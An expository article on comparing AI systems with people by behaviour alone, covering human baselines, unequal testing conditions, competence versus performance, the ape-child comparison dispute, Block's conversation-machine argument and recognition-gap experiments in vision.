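# Comparing AI Systems with People by Behaviour Alone: Human Baselines and Unequal Testing Conditions

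## What it means to compare AI systems with people by behaviour alone

Researchers often judge an AI system by giving it a task, recording what it does, and comparing the result with those of people who did the same task. Most claims that a machine has reached, passed or fallen short of "human level" are based on such comparisons, whether the task is recognising a picture, sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient or holding a conversation.

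*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put 522 questions about photographs and video clips to twenty people and 25 AI models. Each question requires some inference from the scene. In one example, from *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an article by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test, the question is whether two more white books would fit on the library shelves in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Over the whole test, people got 93.1% right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. When the researchers removed the pictures, that model's score fell to 6.6%, so guessing from the wording of the questions accounts for little of its score.

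This is a black-box evaluation, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. The twenty people supply the human baseline, which is data on how a stated group of people performs or behaves on a task, used as the reference for an AI system. The testing conditions are everything about a test besides who takes it, including instructions, practice, examples, tools, time, attempts, incentives, answer format and scoring. Here people and models wrote free-form answers to the same questions, but some conditions differed. For example, certain models cannot take in video and received at most 500 still frames from each clip.

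The choice of questions also affects the human score. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and the researchers kept only the 522 on which every reviewer agreed. This filter favours questions that people find clear, so the 93.1% probably overstates how well people do at visual reasoning in general. The filter does not explain why the best model fails nearly half of the questions that were kept.

### Why researchers rely on behaviour

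Researchers often have no alternative to comparing behaviour alone. Companies rarely disclose how their newest systems work, and even if they did, it might not be possible to study a system's parts separately. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring machines against human abilities, recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.

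A modern neural network consists of many layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and even researchers with open access to all the weights would be far from explaining what the network does. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes how this complexity led researchers to borrow methods from the study of human and animal behaviour. He adds that human decision-making is also opaque. Psychologists have always had to study it largely through what people do.

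Relying on behaviour alone has drawbacks. In *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2024) points out that outsiders cannot check whether a closed model's training data included the test items, or whether the developer trained it on the task itself. The same model may also be unavailable when someone tries to repeat the experiment. She sees a case for giving up psychological tests of closed models in basic science, but thinks they are worth running for practical questions about use and safety, since these are the models people use.

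Human performance needs measuring just as much as AI performance. Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the usual mistake of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) drew 30 items from each of nine common benchmarks (standard question sets with an answer key) and had 117 people respond. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The participants moved sliders instead of picking an option, which may have produced some of the disagreement, but an assumed human score near 100% would still have been far too high.

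### Scoring as well, behaving alike, working the same way

People use the same experiment to ask whether an AI system scores as well as humans, whether it behaves like them, with the same spread of answers, mistakes and uncertainty, and whether it works the same way inside. Ying and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it matches people's accuracy and "human-like" if its pattern of responses resembles theirs. A system can easily be one without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above human level at long division but makes none of the slips that people make.

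We can answer the question about scores directly from behaviour, at least for the test being used. A score measures performance, which is what a system does on a given test. How far performance reveals competence, the underlying capacity, is a further problem.

Comparing behaviour can also show how closely AI systems resemble people, but this takes more than one total score for each. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and ran 50 language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) through them. Many of the items have no correct answer, such as who deserves blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, so accuracy would be meaningless. The researchers instead correlated the average human and model answers across items and squared the correlation to get R², which is 1 when the two averages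 rise and fall together perfectly. On text experiments, the best models reached 0.59. The fair ceiling is 0.93, the score when one half of the human participants predicted the other half, because even people do not predict people perfectly. On video experiments, the best model reached 0.43, compared with a human figure of 0.92.

An AI system and a group of people can give the same average response and still differ in many other ways, so a claim that they behave alike holds only for the respects in which they were compared. Wu and colleagues found that a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, whereas the answers of a group of people would vary. They therefore also asked the models to describe in words how they expected responses to be spread, and compared that spread with the human one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting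 AI performance, calls for comparing error patterns and response times as well as accuracy, because similar totals can hide systematically different failures. *CogGym* leaves out response times.

Behaviour is least informative about whether a machine works in the same way as a person. Ying and colleagues explain why using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries out those steps. Input and output data mostly provide evidence about the first level, and a system could reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human representations. The philosopher Ned Block went further and argued that a system could produce human-like output without any genuine cognitive processing.

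Even two AI systems with similar scores can reach them in different ways. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude called its software tools 3.6 times as often per task.

Behaviour can rule out explanations of how a system works. Ivanova describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", where the reader must say what is too small. Its designers thought that this required knowledge of the world. By 2020 language models answered over 90% correctly. Other researchers then deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentences, or the whole first half, which ought to leave no basis for an answer, and the models still beat chance. Some of their success had come from associations between words. This purely behavioural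 experiment was evidence against one account of how the models worked, but it didn't establish another. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses case studies from vision to show how a human point of view can distort such inferences.

### Nobody can be assigned to be a machine

In a drug trial, the researcher randomly assigns patients to receive the drug or a placebo. Older, sicker and more careful patients then fall into both groups by chance, and with enough patients, any large difference in outcome can be attributed to the drug. A researcher comparing people with language models cannot randomly assign a participant to be one or the other. The two groups therefore differ in every condition the experimenter has not made equal, as well as in being human or machine. Any of these other differences that could explain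 the result is called a confound.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that people take a test either cold or after a practice session. A model takes it either with a bare prompt (the text, and sometimes images, that the model receives as input) or with few-shot examples, a handful of solved problems placed in the prompt. The scores, all made up, are these:

| | Unprepared | With practice or examples |
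|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 90 |
| Model | 65 | 92 |

If people practise and the model gets a bare prompt, people lead by 25 points (90 − 65). If the model gets examples and people get no preparation, the model leads by 22 (92 − 70). The gap is much smaller under matched conditions, which are the same or equivalent in effect. People lead by 5 points when neither side has prepared (70 − 65), and the model leads by 2 when both have (92 − 90).

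The 25-point gap is the sum of the 5-point gap between unprepared people and the unprepared model and the 20 points that people gain from practice. Most of the apparent difference between people and the model therefore arose because the people had practised and the model had not. The two matched comparisons still give different results about who is ahead, but these results are consistent because one comparison measures performance at first sight and the other measures performance after preparation.

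Random assignment works within each arm. A researcher can send some people to the practice session and not others, and can run the same model with and without examples, so preparation caused the 20-point gain in people and the 27-point gain in the model. Only the comparison between the rows lacks random assignment, which is a good reason to fill in all four cells.

"Equivalent in effect" is the hard part of the definition. Ivanova recommends testing people and systems under the same conditions by default and justifying any departure. Burnell and colleagues likewise want the people in the baseline to get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. But the same words can affect people and models differently. Economists routinely pay participants by results, so Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered 23 models money for correct answers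 on eight tasks from experimental economics. The offer had no detectable effect. No money changed hands, so the experiment tested only the effect of the sentence in the prompt, and copying that sentence from the human instructions would not give models the same incentive as people.

Other differences come from the participants themselves. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that people tire and forget, while an algorithm can run the same trial all day, and that people bring a lifetime of experience to a task. Whether a researcher should limit these differences depends on the research question. For example, a study of whether a machine could take over a tiring job should include the effects of human fatigue.

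### The conditions that can differ

Many current models reason step by step before answering, producing intermediate text that the user may never see. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

- Instructions: in a route-choice game reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the agents' prompt asked them to anticipate other players' reactions, and the human instructions did not.
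- Practice and examples: if people manage a task with no training on the spot, Ivanova would not call a model human-level that needs solved examples in its prompt.
- Tools: a system that can search the internet during a history quiz is showing how well it searches, as Burnell and colleagues observe, and a person answering from memory is doing something else. They liken crediting a model with what its harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator.
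- Time: Belotti and colleagues cut models off after 120 seconds or 2,048 tokens (fragments of words), reasoning included. A limit in tokens has no human counterpart.
- Attempts: in Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models get 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try, but average 85.8% when they must get all four in a family of related questions.
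- Incentives: a volunteer with nothing at stake may not try very hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, gives full credit only to reports that describe how the human participants were motivated, because a half-hearted baseline makes the AI look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is.
- Answer format: multiple-choice options allow success by elimination, which is why Guo and colleagues had everyone write free-form answers.
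- Scoring: one of the tasks in *Artificial Effort* is to copy a string of special characters exactly, and models often produced near-matches. The scorer gave them nothing. Partial credit would have told a kinder story.
- Presentation: online participants look at the same image on screens of different sizes, as Cowley and colleagues warn, and a small or blurry target may be lost on some of them.

Nearly all such studies test people and AI systems separately. In a mixed group, where people and AI systems interact with each other, each side's behaviour becomes part of the conditions under which the other is tested.

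Real studies tend to combine several differences in testing conditions. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into exercises in which the diagnostician starts from a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one doctors averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best AI set-up reached 85.5%. Doctors and machines got the same summaries and questioned the same software, and the doctors had no time limit. But the doctors worked alone and were barred from using search engines and other outside sources, while the best AI set-up simulated several panels of physicians in parallel and had a further panel pick the final answer.

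The ban was reasonable because the published cases are online with their solutions. But the 19.9% was scored by generalists without the references and specialists they would normally consult, and the study did not measure how much those would have helped. The elaborate harness explains little of the gap, since o3, the model it used, scored 78.6% with a short, plain prompt. Lenient marking also explains little of it. When physicians rechecked a sample of the automatic marker's verdicts, they found it too strict in four of the five disagreements.

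Giving people the same tools as an AI system can change what a human baseline measures. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build other agents for a simulated business user, two people tried each task under conditions "matched to the agent as closely as practicable". They could question the same simulated user, worked in the same development environment with a soft limit of four hours, and were scored the same way. They could also use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that drove the agent. On most tasks the agent did worse than the better of the two human attempts. The conditions were about as even as they get in such comparisons, but the people had Claude Opus 4.8 available, so comparing the agent with unaided people would require another baseline.

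## What behaviour can show, and when a comparison is fair

A teacher sets an arithmetic exam to find out whether pupils can add and multiply, and the sums on the paper are only a sample. Scores for AI systems are used in the same way. Even if people and a machine sit the same test under well-matched conditions, we still have to infer their abilities from their scores, and that inference can fail for different reasons in each case.

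### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in language in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines, but begins with people. English speakers know the past tense of "swim", but occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday". They easily follow a sentence about a dog that bit a cat, but get lost when the sentence also mentions the cat's owner and the owner's father, with each addition nested inside the previous clause. The longer sentence requires no extra grammar, but the listener has run out of memory or attention. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin doesn't know the language, and more memory would not help.

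Chomsky treats competence as a kind of knowledge, but people disagree about whether machines know anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) therefore define competence and performance without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Psychologists who study people look out for both problems, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models look almost entirely for success without competence.

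Researchers who study babies have long had to deal with failures that don't reflect a lack of knowledge. Babies drop their favourite toys with no sign of concern about where the toys will go. In an adult, this might suggest a failure to understand gravity, but babies also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured where babies looked instead. They put on puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated, and the babies stared longer at the floating one. Firestone concludes that they had known about gravity all along. A longer stare is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, but the experiment does show that dropping toys was poor evidence of ignorance.

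The same method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He lived with a human family and had lessons like those of a young signer. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never learned the rules for putting one phrase inside another. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, these results are much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

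Allowing for a subject's constraints makes a pass or a failure easier to interpret. It isn't generous to the subject, because nobody could have known in advance that the babies would pass the revised test and that Nim would fail his.

### Three ways to make a comparison fair

A species-fair comparison allows for the different constraints each kind of subject faces in showing its competence. Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair in this sense, drawing mostly on vision research.

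**Giving the machine human limits.** People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) may receive every part of a picture in equal detail. If the two give different answers, the cause may be the eye rather than how the mind processes the picture. Researchers can check by passing the machine's images through a model of the retina, and in one experiment this removed part of a famous difference between people and machines. Machine players have also beaten experts at video games with moves that the experts found nonsensical, but some of these machines could see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. Without these advantages, their play might look more human.

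One way to make a comparison fairer is to give people the same limits as the machine. Many classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels even when a picture shows nothing in particular, while a person can simply say so. When experimenters made people choose from such a list too, their answers agreed with the machine's more often than expected by chance. The number of answers allowed can also matter. Two people shown Michelangelo's *David* might answer "man" and "marble", though each would have given the other's word second. Machines usually produce a ranked list of labels and often get credit if the right one is near the top, so Firestone suggests asking people for a list too.

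A fair comparison gives people and machines the version of the task that suits each. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because each values a different reward. In vision, when people and machines were both shown object fragments chosen for people, recognition appeared to be all-or-nothing in people but not in machines. This difference largely disappeared when researchers chose fragments to suit the machine.

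Each of these changes tests one explanation for a difference between people and a machine. If the difference shrinks, that does not prove that the two work alike. For example, restricting people to a short list of labels makes it much easier for them to agree with a machine some of the time. This shows that the machine's odd answers partly reflect the list, but it does not show that the machine sees as people do.

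Firestone asks anyone who claims a deep difference either to test the obvious constraints or to argue that they do not matter, as developmental psychologists already must, but he does not ask every experimenter to do all three. His example is Brain-Score, which rates AI models by how closely their behaviour and internal activity match measurements from brains. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain. Some differences do survive such checks. Firestone thinks one is the trouble that certain image networks had in judging whether two shapes were the same.

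Not every comparison needs to be species-fair. A hospital choosing software to read scans has no reason to blur them to match human eyesight.

### Identical conditions and equivalent ones

Anyone can check whether two groups had identical conditions by reading a description of the procedure. Equivalence is harder to establish because it depends on how the conditions affect each group. The two requirements can also conflict. In the example of the rats and the dollars, identical rewards would have unequal effects, so equivalent rewards have to be different.

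In most real cases, it is less obvious whether a comparison is fair. In one study, chimpanzees and children had to choose between two experimenters. The chimpanzees pointed through a hole in a plastic barrier. The experimenters could not teach the children, aged two to seven, to point at a person this way, so the children put a hand on a printed handprint instead. One could say that both groups faced the same choice and answered in a way that suited them. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, say that the children had an easier task. Comparing the procedures on paper cannot settle which description is right, but letting the chimpanzees use handprints too might.

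Researchers who test people and AI systems under different conditions to make the comparison fair are making an empirical claim, and should support it with evidence that the difference in conditions has the intended effect.

### The dispute over apes and children

Psychologists have argued for decades about when comparisons between human children and great apes are fair. The dispute is a useful precedent because experimenters cannot randomly assign a subject's species, just as they cannot randomly assign whether it is a person or a machine.

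*What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, a 2007 paper by the primatologist Boesch, listed five differences in conditions that were common in studies comparing children with apes. The children lived in families, while the apes lived in captivity. Only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children shared a room with the experimenter, while the apes sat behind a barrier. Young children had a parent nearby, but young apes were tested without their mothers. The tasks and materials were human ones. Boesch also reviewed ten years of leading journals, found 23 studies that directly compared humans with chimpanzees, and counted how many had concluded that humans were superior.

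| Set-up | Studies that found humans superior |
|---|---|
| Barrier for apes only | 13 of 16 |
| No barrier | 1 of 7 |
| Parent present for children only | 11 of 12 |
| No parent present | 3 of 11 |
| Both barrier and parent | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 5 |

Of the eight studies that had only one of the two features, four found humans superior and four did not. But the survey itself has a confound. Researchers choose the set-up and the topic together, so studies with barriers and parents may have concentrated on abilities in which children really are ahead. The counts make the barrier and the parent plausible causes of the difference in results, but to confirm this, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the task the same.

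Leavens and colleagues examined nine studies that had claimed humans understand other minds better than apes do. In all nine, the two groups were recruited differently, had different amounts of relevant experience, and were tested in different places with different procedures. In eight they also differed in age, and one study compared one-year-old infants with apes who were 19 on average. Leavens and colleagues liken this to the intelligence tests that the US Army gave recruits a century ago. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, and the psychologist Carl Brigham attributed this to a decline in the quality of newer immigrants. The obvious alternative was that the longer-settled immigrants had had more time to learn English. Brigham later withdrew his conclusions.

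Two cases show what can happen when a confound gets smaller. One study had found that children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to locate hidden food or toys. Two of the apes had grown up in human homes, where people point all the time, and they did about as well as the children, though two apes is a small sample. Another study had placed toys less than two metres from infants and food six metres from apes, all of it out of reach. About half of the infants pointed from where they were, whereas every ape first moved as close as it could. Leavens and colleagues then placed food at roughly the distance used for the infants' toys and tested 166 chimpanzees, about half of which signalled from where they were. Much else still differed between the two studies, but the later result makes it hard to treat the original one as a discovery about human nature.

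In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, their 2008 reply to Boesch, Tomasello and Call argued that experiments already controlled for most of the differences in testing, and that no evidence showed captive apes to be less capable than wild ones. If anything, apes raised by people seemed to be more capable. In *Great Apes and Human Development* (2018), Tomasello accepts that children and apes were not tested under identical conditions, but thinks that critics overlook what control conditions can rule out. Some apes failed a test of whether they understood that another individual had a false belief, but passed a test of whether they understood that someone did or did not know something. Both tests used the same human experimenter and the same apparatus. If being tested by a human had been enough to make the apes fail, they should have failed both tests.

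This is a good reply to any constraint that would affect both tests equally. It is weaker against a constraint that matters more as the task gets harder, or against inexperience with one particular skill. It also explains a difference between two ape scores, but the disputed claim is about the gap between apes and children.

Tomasello's own history of the field gives the critics some support. Most early experiments found that apes did not understand what others could see or know, but nearly all the experiments required the ape to cooperate with a person, who might, for example, point at the food. His group then had two chimpanzees compete for food. The subordinate chimpanzee took account of whether its dominant rival could see a piece of food and, in later experiments, whether the rival had watched someone hide it. The results changed because the researchers had found a version of the task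 that suited the apes. Apes later passed a false-belief test that measures only where they look, although in many studies they still do not act on what others falsely believe.

Human performance can also vary across cultures. In the studies that Boesch collected, most middle-class Western children passed a standard false-belief test by age four, while most Tainae children in Papua New Guinea had not passed at fourteen. Tomasello cites a study in which pointing, imitation and other early social skills appeared at nearly the same age in three cultures. Both results may be right because they concern different abilities, but they make it risky to assume that one convenient group of children represents the species. Boesch (2020) has since asked for special scrutiny whenever researchers infer a limit of a whole animal species from artificial tests in captivity.

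### What can hold a language model back

Millière and Rathkopf think that research on language models repeats some of these mistakes. They call the general problem anthropocentric bias, which is judging a system by human standards without an adequate reason for applying them. They suspect that it often comes from a well-meant effort to avoid the opposite mistake of seeing human qualities in a machine too readily. The philosopher Elliott Sober said of the same problem in animal research that empiricism is the only safeguard we need.

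One form of this bias is to assume that if a model fails a test, it must lack the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factors, which are influences on performance other than the competence itself.

The most familiar obstacle to a fair comparison is an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires that isn't part of the capacity being measured. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests whether it can report on grammar as well as whether it is sensitive to grammar. The same demand can be harder for some subjects than for others. Keeping count of letters in a scrambled alphabet is a minor inconvenience for a person who can see the alphabet, but it may be why some language models did poorly on a test of analogies.

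A second factor is how much computation a model can do before it answers. A standard language model performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, and theoretical work shows that many problems requiring several steps cannot be solved in one such pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model further passes, much as pen and paper help someone who cannot do a long sum in their head. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can do more computation without writing anything, by repeating its internal processing a variable number of times. In one test item, it had to fill in what was too big when someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The model and the question were the same throughout, so the early mistake was poor evidence that the model could not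 answer the question.

The "ideal conditions" in the definition of competence need a limit on computation. Without one, a system could solve many problems by trying every possible answer, and few people would call that understanding the problem. A claim that a model is competent should therefore indicate how much computation the model needs.

The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which nine plus five makes two. By examining the networks' internals, they found that a network could already contain a general procedure for such sums while memorised answers from training still interfered with it. Its scores on new sums improved only after further training had removed the memorised answers. Until then, judged by its answers alone, it would have seemed to have learned nothing general. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the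 most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. With a closed model, outsiders can test for the first two factors by changing the task or the budget, but they have little hope of testing for interference.

Millière and Rathkopf describe another form of anthropocentric bias, mechanistic chauvinism, in which critics deny that a model is competent because its method is not the human one, even when it does as well as people or better. On their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure that no school teaches can still add, but one that has only memorised a large table of sums cannot, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

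Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for. Human thinking may be the only undisputed example to compare machines with, but if the definition of an ability includes the physical details of how it works in people, no machine could have it, and no experiment would be needed to find this out.

### An inflated picture of people

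Anthropofabulation, Buckner's name for inflating human competence, helps explain why unfair comparisons are easy to miss. A child who takes a test on a parent's lap gets help from the situation. People who assume that human intelligence needs no such help will not think to check whether a chimpanzee taking the same test had similar help.

Buckner sees the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more training data than people do. AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner does not dispute such figures for machines, but he thinks the common-sense figures for people are too low. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so a baby who spends ten minutes with a new toy takes in 6,000 to 7,200 images, though this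 may seem like one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner's rough estimate is tens of thousands of examples. Successive glimpses of a toy are so alike that they can hardly be as informative as that many separate pictures. But one is clearly too low a count, so any ratio calculated from it is wrong.

Buckner also warns that appealing to competence may not settle such arguments, because people can define a competence in different ways, and a disagreement about values can then look like a disagreement about facts. For example, some critics hold that neural networks do not "really" learn, because real learning requires being able to justify what one has learned from formal definitions, as a student does in a mathematical proof. By this standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. Buckner advises suspicion of words like "real" and "genuine" in such claims,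 since a critic can make their meaning stricter each time a machine passes a test.

### Block's conversation machine

Even if a machine succeeded at everything under fair conditions, that would not be enough to show that it is intelligent, according to Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is simply the capacity to give sensible replies in a conversation, whatever the other party says.

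1. The number of words in English is finite, and so is the number of different conversations that two parties could type in an hour.
2. In some of these conversations, one party's replies are all sensible. A very large team with enough time could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, Block suggests, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches for the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
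4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything that a judge might type in the hour. It therefore has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence.
5. But the machine is not intelligent. It only looks up replies, and the programmers did all the thinking.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

The argument is stronger than the usual warning that a short test can mislead. The programmers have already covered every question that fits into the hour, so a longer list of questions would not expose this machine.

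Most objections concern the fifth step. One is that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block disagrees, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce replies its makers had never thought of, whereas any clever pun the conversation machine makes was written by a programmer for that exact conversation. Another objection is that Block gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop calling Jones a genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends partly on how a person produces the moves.

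Other critics object to the size of the list. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid storing so many possibilities, they concede his point that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system.

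Another objection again relies on the distinction between competence and performance. Setting aside boredom, forgetting and death, a person could in principle go on talking sensibly for any length of time, while the machine must stop at the end of its list. Block accepts this. But deciding which limits to set aside requires separating a person's ability to use language from their memory and motivation. These are claims about the parts of a mind, so competence is not a purely behavioural notion.

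Block is not a mechanistic chauvinist. He thinks it would be crude to deny that imagined Martians are intelligent if they behave just as people do but process information quite differently. His argument excludes only one way of producing behaviour, but it goes further than Millière and Rathkopf's example of memorised addition. Testing the memorising adder on a sum outside its table exposes it, while Block's machine has no such gap.

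The impossible size of the list helps people who evaluate real systems, because it lets them rule out stored answers in some cases. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to pick two numbers of up to twenty digits, and no computer could store an answer for each. If a system gets such sums right without outside help when someone picks the numbers at random, it must be working them out in some way. This conclusion depends on the limits of storage and the random choice of numbers as well as on behaviour. It does not extend to questions from a published exam, which may have been in the model's training data. Block thought that a modest stock of stored conversations, plus some tricks for changing the subject, might do as well as most people in a conversation test. Such a mixture of memory and shortcuts is a more realistic worry than his original machine.

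### How to test an excuse

When the babies, the chimpanzees and the language models failed, their defenders blamed the test. If defenders can always do this, no test could ever show that a claim of competence is false.

Leavens and colleagues make a similar criticism of researchers who deny abilities to apes. These researchers had proposed that pointing something out merely to share interest in it reveals a motive special to humans. When others reported apes doing so, the first group replied that the apes might have had a different motive. But infants who cannot yet talk cannot confirm their motives either. Leavens and colleagues conclude that claims about hidden mental causes are unfalsifiable, and prefer to explain performance by what each individual has had the chance to learn. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a hypothesis about a hidden capacity can be falsified if it predicts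 a pattern of results across several tasks and the pattern does not appear.

Anyone who excuses a poor result should therefore begin by naming the constraint. Millière and Rathkopf require that the constraint actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Buckner's warning applies to the second requirement, because a defender can define the ability so narrowly that everything difficult about the test counts as auxiliary. The best protection is to settle the definition before anyone sees the results.

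Experiments can test whether the constraint lowers performance. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of puzzles, and its defenders blame the counting that the puzzles require. Researchers rewrite the puzzles to remove the counting, and the model's score rises to 80%. The new puzzles may just be easier, so the researchers also give both sets to people, who score 85% on the original set and 90% on the new one. Removing the counting raised the model's score by 40 points and people's by 5, which suggests that counting was especially hard for the model. But people had little room to improve from 85%, so it is also worth testing the model on counting alone. If it counts well, counting does not explain its low score on the original puzzles.

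Help can also supply the ability being tested. A few solved examples in a prompt may show a model what kind of answer the experimenter wants, or they may teach it the method. Pen and paper are safe to allow in a test of long division because they are useless to someone who never learned to divide. Researchers can check other kinds of help by giving them to a system that clearly lacks the ability and seeing whether its score rises too.

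Lack of motivation is the hardest excuse for a failure to test. Ross (2018), in *Two fallacies in comparisons between humans and non-humans*, objects to assuming that animals can't do something because they don't do it. Apes who have learned some language use it mainly to ask for things, and perhaps telling stories doesn't interest them. Ross notes that people keep no records of how all their neighbours smell, and a dog that reasoned the same way might conclude that people are stupid. The objection is fair, but on its own it could excuse almost any failure. Researchers can test for lack of motivation by finding a task that gives the subject a reason to use the ability, as Tomasello's group did when they let chimpanzees compete for food. If apes still told no stories when a story would get them something they wanted, lack of interest would be a much less plausible explanation.

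When people do badly, researchers should also check whether the testing conditions explain the result. Doctors in the diagnosis study by Nori and colleagues may have scored low because they had no outside help. Researchers could test this by giving a second group of doctors their usual resources and using cases whose solutions are not already online.

No series of experiments can rule out every excuse for a failure. Firestone allows that Nim might still have learned a language under an even more accommodating test. But the project had already removed the most obvious obstacle, and anyone who blames another should be able to say what it is and how a new test would remove it.

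## Experiments on seeing and hearing

Perception researchers can often directly test an excuse for a poor result by changing one feature of a picture or sound and repeating the experiment. Several well-known differences between people and machines have shrunk when researchers did this. Most of the early experiments used image classifiers that are now old, so their results are of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods on newer models.

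### The recognition gap

A photograph of an aeroplane can lose most of its area and still be recognisable, until one more small cut makes it meaningless. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, measured how sudden this change is. Their search went roughly as follows:

1. Take a picture that most people recognise.
2. Make several slightly poorer versions of it, by cutting away 20% at a corner or lowering the resolution by 20%.
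3. Show these to people. If at least half of them recognise a version, repeat step 2 with that version.
4. Stop when fewer than half recognise any of the poorer versions. The last recognisable picture is a minimal crop.

The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal crop minus the share who recognise a version reduced by one more step. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked and that are "critical for recognition".

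But the search that produced the crops stopped at the point where human recognition dropped sharply, and there was no reason to expect a machine's recognition to drop at the same point. Funke and colleagues therefore ran a similar search with BagNet-33 in place of people. This neural network classifies pictures from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it can handle very small crops. On the photographs from the original study, BagNet-33's gap was 0.99.

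The human gap and the network's gap measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the network's vision is even more all-or-nothing than a person's. The human gap is the difference between the shares of a group that recognised each of two crops, while the network's gap is the difference between the probabilities that a single network gave to the right label. Such networks tend to be overconfident, so these probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. Only three of the nine usable photographs had a minimal crop, because the network did not reliably recognise the other six even when they were whole. In a larger set, about 60% of the photographs had one, and the gap was again large.

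The human figure also depends on which pairs of images Ullman and colleagues averaged. They included only pairs in which more than 65% of people recognised the minimal crop and fewer than 20% recognised the poorer version, so every pair had a gap of at least 0.45.

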